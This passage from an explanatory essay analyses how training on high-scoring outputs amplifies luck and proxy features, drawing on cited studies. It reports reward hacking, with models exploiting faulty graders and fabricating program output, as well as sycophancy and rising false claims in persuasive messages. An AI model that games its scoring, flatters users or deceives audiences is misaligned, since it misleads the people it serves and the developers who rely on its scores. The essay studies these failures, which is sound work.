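The original model solved 22 of the competition problems at most five times in those 1,408 attempts. Self-training raised the success rate on 0 to 2 of these problems in each run, while training on the stronger model's solutions raised it on 8 to 11. On the ten problems the original model had never solved, the methods differed too little to draw a conclusion. These results support the view that training on winners mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, at least over three short rounds.

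Self-training also caused losses that were not visible in the average score. On 1,163 easier problems, the version trained with the answer key gained 5.6 points in average accuracy but stopped reliably solving 106 of them. The majority-vote version lost 88, while the untrained copy typically appeared to lose 8 over the same number of evaluations. Xu and colleagues had picked problems near the boundary between success and failure for the model, so the losses would be rarer in an ordinary set. The answer key marked final answers correctly, so many of the 106 losses probably came from the training step rather than from lucky passes.

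Results also varied between runs of the same method. Three runs of majority-vote training changed accuracy by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points, so a developer who tried it only once could have concluded either that it helps or that it hurts.

Using the majority vote as a reward in reinforcement learning was even less stable. On the competition problems, all three runs ended with the model repeating itself endlessly. In one run, the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between two rounds, while the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47% to 96%. A developer who tracked only the vote's accuracy would have missed the model's breakdown.

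## Drift toward features that raise the score but not the quality

In the failed majority-vote runs, the score rose while the model broke down. A *proxy feature* can explain this, but fresh luck can't. A proxy feature is a property of outputs, such as the hint of free shoes, that raises the score without raising the target. Outputs that have it keep their advantage round after round.

### One round with a proxy feature

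The shop's example has so far treated the true click rate as the target. Now split that rate into two parts. The target is the clicks from people who might buy shoes, and the proxy effect is the extra clicks from people who leave when they see the price. For each advertisement,

score = target + proxy effect + luck.

Suppose the three parts are independent and follow normal distributions. The covariance formula for traits then applies to the target and to the proxy effect:

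change in target = selection intensity × variance of target ÷ standard deviation of scores

change in proxy effect = selection intensity × variance of proxy effect ÷ standard deviation of scores.

As before, luck affects selection only by increasing the standard deviation of the scores, so it slows progress and drift by the same factor. The ratio of progress to drift depends only on the variances of the target and the proxy effect.

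In the usual units of 0.27 percentage points, let the target have a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy effect a standard deviation of 0.5. If the shop keeps the top 10%, the winners' average margin divides up like this:

| Views per version | From the target | From the proxy effect | From luck | Total measured margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 3.06 | 4.02 |
| 4,000 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 1.17 | 2.63 |
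| 16,000 | 1.43 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 2.15 |
| Unlimited | 1.57 | 0.39 | 0 | 1.96 |

The target gains four times as much as the proxy effect in every row. More views remove the luck, but even with unlimited views, a fifth of the margin comes from the proxy effect and has no connection to buyers. A retest also removes the luck but not the proxy effect. After a test with 1,000 views, the winners' margin would fall from 4.02 to 0.96 in a retest. Only 0.77 of the remaining 0.96 is real, though the shop might reasonably count all of it.

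The target still rises in this model, and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that this can hold even when quality and error are related. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) For normal distributions and a very high pass mark, they find that

winners' average target ≈ pass mark × (variance of target + covariance of target and error) ÷ variance of scores.

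They assume that the target varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive result. Without that assumption, the target can fall. For example, if the target has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their correlation is −0.75, then their covariance is −1.5 and the sum in brackets is −0.5. Luck does not covary with the target, so the shop's target would fall only if a proxy effect varied more than quality does and was strongest in bad advertisements.

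Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where the errors are long-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst outputs. In that case, raising the pass mark pushes the winners' average quality towards its minimum.

### Why the balance shifts over rounds

Selection shrinks the larger source of variance faster. In one round, each source loses a fraction of its variance equal to 0.83 times its share of the variance in scores. With 1,000 views, the target loses 16% of its variance and the proxy effect loses 4%.

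Suppose the generator then recombines the two properties so that an advertisement's quality doesn't predict whether it hints at free shoes. By the tenth round, the gain in the target has fallen from 0.77 to 0.30, while the gain in the proxy effect has fallen only from 0.19 to 0.15, so the ratio between them has dropped from four to one to about two to one. If the scores contained no luck, the ratio would fall to 1.6 to one by the second round, because selecting on precise scores removes differences in quality much faster.

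This shift depends on the recombination. If the generator copied its winners' exact combinations instead, the ratio would stay at four to one. An advertisement that hints at free shoes can win with less quality, so the hint and quality become negatively correlated among the winners. In this model, that correlation exactly offsets the shift.

### Ten rounds of progress, then decline

A pass/fail example shows how the target itself can rise and then fall. Suppose 10% of a generator's outputs are good and pass the test 60% of the time. Another 1% are persuasive but bad and pass 70% of the time. The remaining 89% are plainly bad and pass 40% of the time. If the developer keeps every output that passes and the generator copies the mix exactly, the win-probability formula gives:

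| Rounds completed | Good | Persuasive but bad | Plainly bad | Pass rate of the new batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1% | 89% | 42% |
| 5 | 42% | 9% | 49% | 51% |
| 10 | 62% | 29% | 10% | 61% |
| 15 | 49% | 50% | 1% | 65% |
| 20 | 31% | 69% | under 1% | 67% |
| 30 | 9% | 91% | under 1% | 69% |

The share of good outputs grows as long as they pass more often than the average output. At first they do, because most of the other outputs are plainly bad. By round ten the plainly bad outputs are mostly gone and the average pass rate has reached 61%. Good outputs pass 60% of the time, so their share begins to shrink. The main difference left to select on is the small one between good outputs and persuasive ones, which pass slightly more often.

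A developer who tracked the pass rate would see thirty rounds of steady improvement. Checking the test in advance might not help either. At the start, bad outputs pass 40.3% of the time on average, so the test looks helpful, and by the rule for two classes, good outputs should take over. That prediction fails because the bad outputs don't all have the same pass rate.

Luck mainly changes when the share of good outputs peaks. If coin flips replaced half of the test results, the pass rates would be 55%, 60% and 45%, and the good share would peak at 58% after about 18 rounds, then decline. Starting with a tenth as many persuasive outputs would delay the peak by only about four rounds. In a small batch, though, chance could remove the persuasive kind entirely, since the first fifty outputs would contain none about 60% of the time.

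In this calculation, filtering outputs by score and training the generator to copy the winners are enough to produce the drift. The generator needs no information about the test and no goal of raising its score or persuading people.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide evidence for the filter's part in this. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. They prove that if a developer draws *N* answers and keeps the one with the highest score, then

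change in average trait = *N* × covariance of the trait and (score rank)^(*N* − 1),

where the rank runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answer to 1 for the highest. This is the Price equation again, with *N* × rank^(*N* − 1) as the relative win probability. In a choice among four, an answer near the top has almost four times the average chance of winning, and one at the median has half.

Researchers tested this on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available models trained to predict human preferences. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had an ordinary language model answer the questions and kept its highest-scoring answers. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy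 on the questions where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The language model stayed the same, so selection alone caused both changes.

### Random errors and errors that a model can learn

Experiments that corrupt the score support the distinction between luck and proxy features. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic scoring for language models and concluded that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slowed learning, although they could lower final accuracy when training time was limited. Wrong passes that a model could learn to trigger did more damage. In one study, incomplete tests of computer programs inflated the training score by 8.37 points, while accuracy on separate problems changed by only 0.2.

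In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to add and subtract decimals. With exact scoring, the share of problems the models solved rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random scoring errors mostly delayed this improvement. The researchers then marked every answer that contained a chosen word as correct, even if it was wrong.

Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under exact scoring. With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct working, and its progress stalled early because nearly every answer now passed. With "python", it wrote code and made up the output.

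Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases and found that the most important factors were how common the phrase was at the start and whether it tended to appear in correct answers. Phrases linked to wrong answers led to collapse when they were common, but usually faded away when they were less common, even though they guaranteed a pass. The win-probability formula predicts that the less common phrases would spread, so it may overstate the danger from rare features when a model is learning other habits at the same time.

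In another test, the scoring accepted answers that were close enough to the right one. Accepting only answers that were too high, or only ones that were too low, halved the range of accepted errors but led to worse results. A low error rate at the start therefore does not guarantee safety.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, compared random and targeted errors in a picture-choosing loop like that of Ferbach and colleagues, with the same ten classes. Simulated users liked aeroplanes most and each following class a little less than the one before. In each round, the generator trained on a selected half of its pictures. When the users chose honestly, the generator again produced more and more aeroplanes.

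The researchers then reversed 20% of the choices between pairs of pictures. When they picked which choices to reverse at random, the generator still made a reasonable share of the two favourite classes, but when they picked the reversals that would do the most damage, it came to produce mostly the least-liked classes. Adding real photographs to the training data moved the mix of classes it produced closer to the mix in the photographs, but not closer to what users wanted.

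Their theory explains the difference by the covariance between the tastes behind the false choices and the users' own tastes. The pictures are guaranteed to keep getting better for users if this covariance is positive, but not if it is negative.

The experiment is weaker evidence that random errors only cause delay. With random reversals, user satisfaction rose slightly and then fluctuated, and the results varied greatly between runs. The targeted errors also came from an attacker who searched for the most harmful choices, so they show how harmful a 20% error rate can be rather than what an ordinary proxy feature would do.

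### Winning over simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested one round of something close to the shop's loop. They had two open language models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 real products, candidates or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

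For each item, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played these people from short biographies. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then trained the model on the version most of them preferred, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the simulated people's comments.

The trained models then competed against their untrained versions. GPT-4o compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles to look for false claims. These are the results for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, where the gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%:

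| Task and model | Gain, in points | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% | 6.6% |

Text feedback gave Qwen a larger gain on social media, 7.5 points, and raised its rate of false claims there to 4.8%. El and Zou also measured populist language in the campaign statements and encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts. Harm increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons across measures, models and methods, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The two exceptions were Llama's false claims on social media, which fell with both methods.

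Some of the increases are tiny. After rejection-sampling fine-tuning, Llama made false sales claims in about one more pitch in 1,024. The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection-sampling fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised deception by 5.7%.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the study with simulated people described only by details such as age, income and education. False sales claims and populist language still increased, by an average of 18% and 19%. False claims in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

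It is unclear how much of the increases selection explains. When there are two versions per item, selection can at most double a feature's share. But false claims in Qwen's posts rose by a factor of 2.4 after rejection-sampling fine-tuning, from about 17 posts to 41. With counts this small, the excess over doubling could be chance, but the model may also have generalised from a few false posts to a looser way of writing. Qwen's false sales claims increased with almost no gain in sales, so they can hardly have been a trade-off for higher sales.

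The study also doesn't separate luck from stable audience preference. Each simulated person chose once per pair, so a version that won eleven to nine might have lost if the same people had voted again. Repeated votes on the same pairs would show how much of the selection was luck and whether the audience consistently preferred the false versions.

A test with real people suggests that the sales gain, at least, was mostly not luck. They preferred pitches from the Llama model trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. But they chose between two pitches, which gave them little chance to notice an invented detail. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone.

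### What a higher click rate leaves unmeasured

Meta's advertising model, AdLlama, learned from noisy clicks, and its gains persisted with new users. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs of advertisements written by people. The two ads in each pair differed only in their main text, and each had at least 2,000 views. They trained a scoring model to predict which text in a pair had the higher click rate, then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write texts with high predicted scores.

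The scoring model picked the text with the higher measured click rate in only about 57% of new pairs. Luck affects these measured rates, so with the shop's spread of true click rates and 2,000 views per version, even someone who knew the true rates would pick the measured winner only about 70% of the time. Millions of pairs can still show which kinds of wording tend to get more clicks.

Meta then ran a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A random half could use AdLlama's suggestions, and the others got suggestions from a model trained to imitate good advertisements. Click rates were 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The reported error implies a range of about 1% to 13% for the gain. But these clicks weren't used in training, so luck in the training data can't have inflated the result.

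The model also drifted during training. It tended to write longer and longer texts, so the researchers added a penalty for length. After enough training, the texts became repetitive or irrelevant while the predicted score kept rising, so the researchers chose an earlier version of the model, using a second scoring model and a small number of human judgements. Advertisers also chose which suggestions to run. The good result therefore came from one round of training with several checks, and it doesn't show what would happen if Meta repeatedly retrained the model on clicks from its own advertisements.

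New users may still respond to the same features that raise the score but not the quality. Clicks are only a proxy for purchases, and they don't show whether buyers kept what they bought, whether the text misled them, or whether people who didn't buy felt they had wasted their time. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026), which trains models to predict clicks on headlines, warns that such a model could be used to write clickbait because it predicts clicks, not whether readers benefit.

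OpenAI had this problem with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes may have made the model sycophantic. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because trials with users had gone well. It withdrew the update after users complained.

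## How selection on outcomes makes predictions overconfident

When a generator's outputs are predictions, training on the highest scorers can make it overconfident, meaning that its stated probabilities are more extreme than the observed frequencies. For example, events it rates at 90% might happen 70% of the time, and events it rates at 10% might happen 30% of the time. Overconfidence in this sense is different from a confident tone, since a model can write "certainly" next to a probability of 60%. It is also different from inflated reports of progress, like those in Hu and Tang's loops, where the developer misjudges the model.

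Researchers usually sort a model's forecasts into about ten groups by stated probability and compare each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The average gap is the *calibration error*. A value of 0.20 means that the stated probabilities are off by 20 percentage points on average. The measure doesn't show whether forecasts are too extreme or too cautious, and a low value doesn't prove skill. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025), one of 100 cardinals will become pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about them.

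### Three forecasts of an even chance

Suppose the shop asks its generator how likely a new advertisement is to beat the current one in next week's test. The true chance is one half, and the generator answers three times, with 10%, 50% and 90%. The shop scores each forecast by its squared error, so lower is better:

| Forecast | Error if the new advertisement wins | Error if it loses | Average error |
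|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

If the shop keeps only the best forecast, it keeps the 90% forecast when the new advertisement wins and the 10% forecast when it loses. The correct forecast, 50%, is never selected, so after training on many such questions, the generator answers 10% half the time and 90% half the time. Its expected error is 0.41, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. The selected forecasts had an error of only 0.01, so the shop can't detect the generator's larger error from their scores.

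This is the gambling problem again, with extreme forecasts as the gambles, so more questions don't help. The generator's answers still average 50%, so averaging many of them would give a good forecast, but a user who asks only once gets a bad one.

A fixed pass mark has a similar effect. If the shop keeps every forecast with a squared error below 0.1, only forecasts above 68% or below 32% can pass.

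*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 project in which Halawi and colleagues had a language model write several forecasts, with reasoning, for each question. They then used the outcomes to pick high-scoring forecasts for fine-tuning.

### Why a proper scoring rule doesn't prevent this

Squared error is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get the best average score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has a true chance of *p* and the forecast is *q*, then

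average squared error = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part of the result is luck that no forecaster can avoid. The second part is zero when the forecast equals the true chance and positive otherwise. A rule is *strictly* proper if, as here, every forecast other than the true chance does worse on average. The log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper.

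The guarantee is about the average score, so it holds only if the reward rises in proportion to the score. MacKay (2025) explains in *Who has the best probabilities?* that a bonus for passing a threshold or a prize for first place breaks the guarantee. MacKay's mathematics department at the University of York runs prediction tournaments for football championships. A player in second or third place near the end has a reason to report 100% when they believe 55%, because a safe forecast won't change the ranking. After the department switched to the log score, some players gambled this way and finished with a score of minus infinity because they had given zero probability to something that happened.

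Copying whichever forecast came first favours the same gambles, even though the generator isn't trying to win.

MacKay's figures also show that a single result is weak evidence of skill. Suppose one forecaster gives the correct 50% for an event and another gives 60%. The second forecaster's average penalty is 0.01 per question, but luck moves the score by 0.1 on each question. The worse forecaster wins half the time on one question, about 16% of the time over 100 questions, and about 2% of the time over 400.

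Scoring each forecaster on many questions before selecting helps, but only if the outcomes don't depend on the same chance event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts about American politics made before the 2024 presidential election. Suppose each of 100 events has a 90% chance if one party wins and a 10% chance if the other does, and both parties are equally likely to win. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who assumes the first party will win says 90% every time. Their average error is about 0.09 if the guess is right and 0.73 if it is wrong, so this forecaster beats the honest one half the time, even with 100 questions.

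Paleka and colleagues call this a winner's curse, because the top model of many compared probably ranks first partly because of overconfidence. They say it is unclear whether current language models make consistent bets of this kind, since their forecasts often contradict each other.

### Overconfidence from rescaled rewards

Reinforcement learning can make forecasts overconfident even when the model learns from every forecast. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, weights each answer by how far its score is above or below the average for a group of answers to the same question. The standard version also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division causes severe overconfidence when outcomes are partly random.

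Their first experiment used artificial data and a simple table of probabilities as the model. They created 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category a random true rate between 0 and 1, and drew each answer at random using its category's rate. The model could output any whole percentage from 1 to 99, and its reward was the log score. Standard GRPO trained it to output 1% for every category with a true rate below one half and 99% for every category above.

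The second experiment used results from real biology. Scientists had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce the activity of about 2,000 genes, one at a time, and measured what changed in the cells. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. They tested it on genes that it had not seen in training. PPO and RLOO in this table are two other reinforcement learning methods, neither of which divides by the spread of a group's scores:

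| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy, CRISPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Every method had nearly the same accuracy, measured as the share of forecasts on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The overconfident model was also worse at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. When an event that happened was paired with one that didn't in the artificial data, the model gave the first a higher probability in 75% of pairs, compared with 82% for the other methods.

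The choice of when to test each method probably made the CRISPR gap look larger. The researchers tested three of the four methods at the point in training where each had scored best on a separate set of questions. They tested standard GRPO at the same late point, although its score had started to fall much earlier, because they wanted to see where its forecasts would end up. Stopping its training earlier might have limited the damage.

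### How the division feeds on itself

The division causes overconfidence because it shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a group contains forecasts of 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01. If it doesn't, they are 0.25, 0.49 and 0.81. The errors are more than twice as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so dividing by the spread reduces the differences between forecasts much more when the 90% forecast does badly.

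The next table shows how strongly training pushes each forecast up or down on average, where a positive number means that the forecast becomes more probable:

| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.013 | −0.59 |
| 70% | +0.027 | +0.22 |
| 90% | −0.013 | +0.36 |

Without the division, only the correct forecast gains. With it, the 90% forecast gains most.

Bereket and Leskovec derive the general pattern. A correct average gives the two possible results weights of *p* and 1 − *p*. The division changes these weights to approximately

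*p* ÷ (spread of scores if the event happens) and (1 − *p*) ÷ (spread of scores if it doesn't).

If a group's forecasts are all close together, the new weights lead to a simple rule for both squared error and the log score:

odds that training aims for = true odds × odds that the model currently states.

An event with a 70% chance has odds of 2.33 to 1. If the model already forecasts 70%, training pushes the forecast towards odds of 5.44 to 1, which is 84%. When the forecast reaches 84%, the target rises to 93%, and then to 97%. The forecast stops rising only at the top of the range. For events with a true chance below one half, the same rule pushes forecasts towards zero.

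The loop doesn't start immediately. In Bereket and Leskovec's calculations, the division did almost no harm while the forecasts covered the whole range evenly, because the two spreads were then equal. The distortion appeared once the forecasts gathered around the true probability, and grew as they became more extreme.

The division is also harmless in the even-chance example because the spreads are equal, and GRPO would favour the 50% forecast with or without it. Keeping only the best forecast still produces overconfidence there, so the two procedures cause it in different ways.

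### The distortion can take other forms

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extended this analysis in October 2026 to questions with more than two possible answers. For a large group of forecasts based on the same evidence, they prove that the division makes training aim for probabilities in proportion to

true probability of an outcome ÷ spread of the scores when that outcome occurs,

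apart from a small constant in the denominator. If the likelier outcomes have the smaller spreads, the forecasts become too extreme. Otherwise, training can flatten them or move probability from one outcome to another. For example, suppose a model's forecasts cluster around 30% for an event with a true chance of 70%. Its stated odds are 0.43 to 1, and multiplying by 2.33 gives even odds, so training aims for 50% at that point. This is more cautious than the truth, although the aim will rise again as the forecasts do.

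In their own experiments, the forecasts became too extreme. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a language model with 106 billion parameters, to search a news archive and then forecast events from the betting site Polymarket. They compared training with and without the division, using squared error as the reward in one pair of runs and the log score in another. These are the results on 230 new events after 39 training steps, with squared error added up over all possible answers, so that it runs from 0 to 2:

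| Reward | Error with the division | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model had an error of 0.731, so training with the division made its forecasts worse than no training. In the first pair, part of the gap came from unusable answers (121 of 3,188 with the division and 3 without it). But in the second pair, both models gave about the same number of unusable answers, and the gap was just as large. The difference in how often the models picked the right outcome was not statistically significant in either pair.

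The proof doesn't fully cover such a system, because it assumes that all attempts at a question share the same evidence, and different attempts usually find different articles.

### Models trained on real events

In several experiments, training on one-off events did not make models overconfident. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists noisy outcomes and the scarcity of similar events among the main difficulties of this training, but luck can average out over many questions. Suppose 100 events each have a true chance of 70%. In the roughly 70 that happen, a forecast of 90% has a squared error 0.08 lower than a forecast of 70%. In the other 30, its squared error is 0.32 higher, so its total over all 100 events is about 4 higher.

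Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions and about 100,000 generated ones. They tested two methods that skip the division, a modified GRPO and one called ReMax. Turtel and colleagues later trained the larger Qwen3-32B, also without the division, on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a model to search for its own evidence, using about 2,100 Polymarket questions. All three experiments reduced calibration error:

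| Model | Test questions | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, modified GRPO | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.054 |
| 14-billion-parameter model, ReMax | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus, a forecasting site | 0.218 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.173 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3.5-35B with search | 265 from Polymarket | 0.185 | 0.128 |

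The ReMax figure comes from combining seven forecasts per question, but combining forecasts doesn't always improve calibration. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained Qwen3-32B, its calibration error rose slightly on both sets of questions.

The last row is the weakest evidence. With 265 questions in ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically show an error of 0.06 or 0.07 by chance. The untrained model also gave no answer 21% of the time, so the two figures don't cover the same questions. The trained model's average squared error was 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Its forecasts had become better calibrated but were still not very useful. Afifi and colleagues used GRPO but don't report whether they kept the division.

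In 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from a model trained with standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% for the version without the division. Some extreme forecasts are justified, because many questions have an almost certain answer, but this model's forecasts were often more extreme than its reasoning supported. In one case, the reasoning described an event's probability as "extremely low, almost zero", but the forecast was exactly 0. Another response included the words "unless I'm missing something, the probability is 1".

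The problem worsened when the researchers increased the training data to around 100,000 questions, and some of the models trained with the division drifted towards forecasts of 0% or 100%. Models trained with the modified GRPO, which omits the division, sometimes wrote ungrammatical fragments or switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, so the researchers added penalties for such text. With these penalties, 13.1% of forecasts were in the extreme ranges after training on the larger dataset.

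They also showed the model each question only once. Repeating questions after their outcomes were known led to severe overfitting, because the model learned what had happened instead of how to forecast. Repetition may also cause overconfidence, but it doesn't always. Bereket and Leskovec went through their CRISPR data 16 times, and the methods without the division stayed well calibrated on new genes.

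### Does the choice of scoring rule matter?

In theory, any strictly proper rule should teach honest probabilities. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested this by training the same 120-billion-parameter model with five different rules. They used 7,076 questions about news events for training and another 965 for testing, and left out the division in every run:

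| Scoring rule | Calibration error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Log score | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Squared error | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The log score penalizes confident mistakes most heavily, and training with it produced the lowest calibration error. The Beta(8,8) rule is mainly sensitive to differences near 50% and scores forecasts of 90% and 99% almost the same, which may be why it improved calibration least. But the main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The researchers repeated only the log score and squared error, with three runs each, and found that small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

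Practical adjustments can also stop a scoring rule from being proper. Developers often limit how low the log score can go, because a forecast of zero for something that happens would otherwise score minus infinity. Ye and colleagues show that if the score treats every probability below 0.1% as 0.1%, a model scores better by giving a very rare event a probability of 0% than by giving its true probability. This only affects forecasts at the ends of the range, so it can't explain errors of 20 or 30 percentage points.

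### The step that causes overconfidence

Noisy outcomes alone do not make a model overconfident, and recording errors can make it underconfident. If a developer records 3% of outcomes wrongly, a model trained with a proper reward learns to assign 97% to events that are certain. Paleka and colleagues similarly argue that, with a constant rate of recording errors, a forecaster can improve its log score by avoiding extreme probabilities.

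Training only on selected forecasts doesn't by itself cause overconfidence either. In the even-chance example, suppose the shop keeps each forecast with a probability of one minus its squared error, which is the proportional selection that Russo analyses. The 50% forecast, which is correct, is kept 75% of the time, and each extreme forecast 59% of the time. If the three were equally common at first, the correct forecast's share rises from 33% to 39%. The outcomes are as random as before and the generator still learns only from selected forecasts, but it shifts toward the correct forecast.

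Forecasts become overconfident when losses count too little relative to gains. For an event with an even chance, a forecast of 90% scores 0.24 better than a forecast of 50% if the event happens and 0.56 worse if it doesn't. Keeping only the best forecast counts the gain and ignores the larger loss. Dividing by the spread of the scores counts both but can shrink the loss more than the gain, as it does for the event with a 70% chance.

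The evidence is stronger for the division than for the strict filter. Experiments with several models support the effect of the division, and removing it fixed most of the problem. The argument for the strict filter is mainly arithmetic, because these experiments all used graded rewards. How far a language model trained only on its best forecasts would move towards 0% and 100% also depends on how many forecasts it makes per question and how much they differ.

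## Ways to reduce the error, and what they cost

Removing the division by the group's spread fixed most of the overconfidence in forecasts, and conditioning on average outcomes prevents much of the gambling. Neither change makes the scores more accurate. The shop has to test more to improve them, and extra trials for one advertisement leave fewer for the others.

### More candidates or more trials

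Suppose the shop can afford 64 trials, each of which shows one advertisement to 1,000 people. It could test 64 advertisements once each, or fewer advertisements several times. Averaging *k* trials divides the variance of luck by *k*. If the target has a standard deviation of 1 and luck in a single trial has a standard deviation of *L*, then

expected true margin of the top scorer = average highest of *n* standard normal draws ÷ √(1 + *L*²/*k*).

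The average highest draw is 2.34 for 64 candidates, 2.07 for 32, 1.77 for 16 and 1.42 for 8, which gives these true margins:

| Split of 64 trials | *L* = 0.5 | *L* = 1 | *L* = 2 | *L* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 candidates, one trial each | 2.10 | 1.66 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| 32 candidates, two trials each | 1.95 | 1.69 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| 16 candidates, four trials each | 1.71 | 1.58 | 1.25 | 0.79 |
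| 8 candidates, eight trials each | 1.40 | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The noisier the test, the more trials each candidate should get. At the shop's usual noise level (*L* = 2), four trials each works best, but using two or eight loses only 4% to 7% of the gain, so a rough estimate of the noise is enough to choose the number of trials.

These figures are for a shop that wants one advertisement to run. Training needs several winners, which favours testing more candidates. If the shop trains on the best eight, their average true margin is 0.72 with 64 candidates and 0.71 with 32. With 16 it falls to 0.54, because half of the candidates win.

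When the total number of views is fixed, extra trials per advertisement also leave fewer rounds. In the earlier example, four rounds with 1,000 views per advertisement raised the average true click rate from 3% to 3.69%. A single round with 4,000 views per advertisement uses the same total but would raise the rate to only 3.34%, although it requires retraining once instead of four times.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, make the same argument for programs that search for good numerical settings by repeatedly fitting a probability distribution to their best samples. They point out that the most important decisions are between candidates near the cut-off, which are the hardest to tell apart. To rank two advertisements correctly 95% of the time, the shop would need 22 trials of each if their true rates differ by one unit, and 87 if they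 differ by half a unit. Ranking therefore takes more trials as the candidates become more alike.

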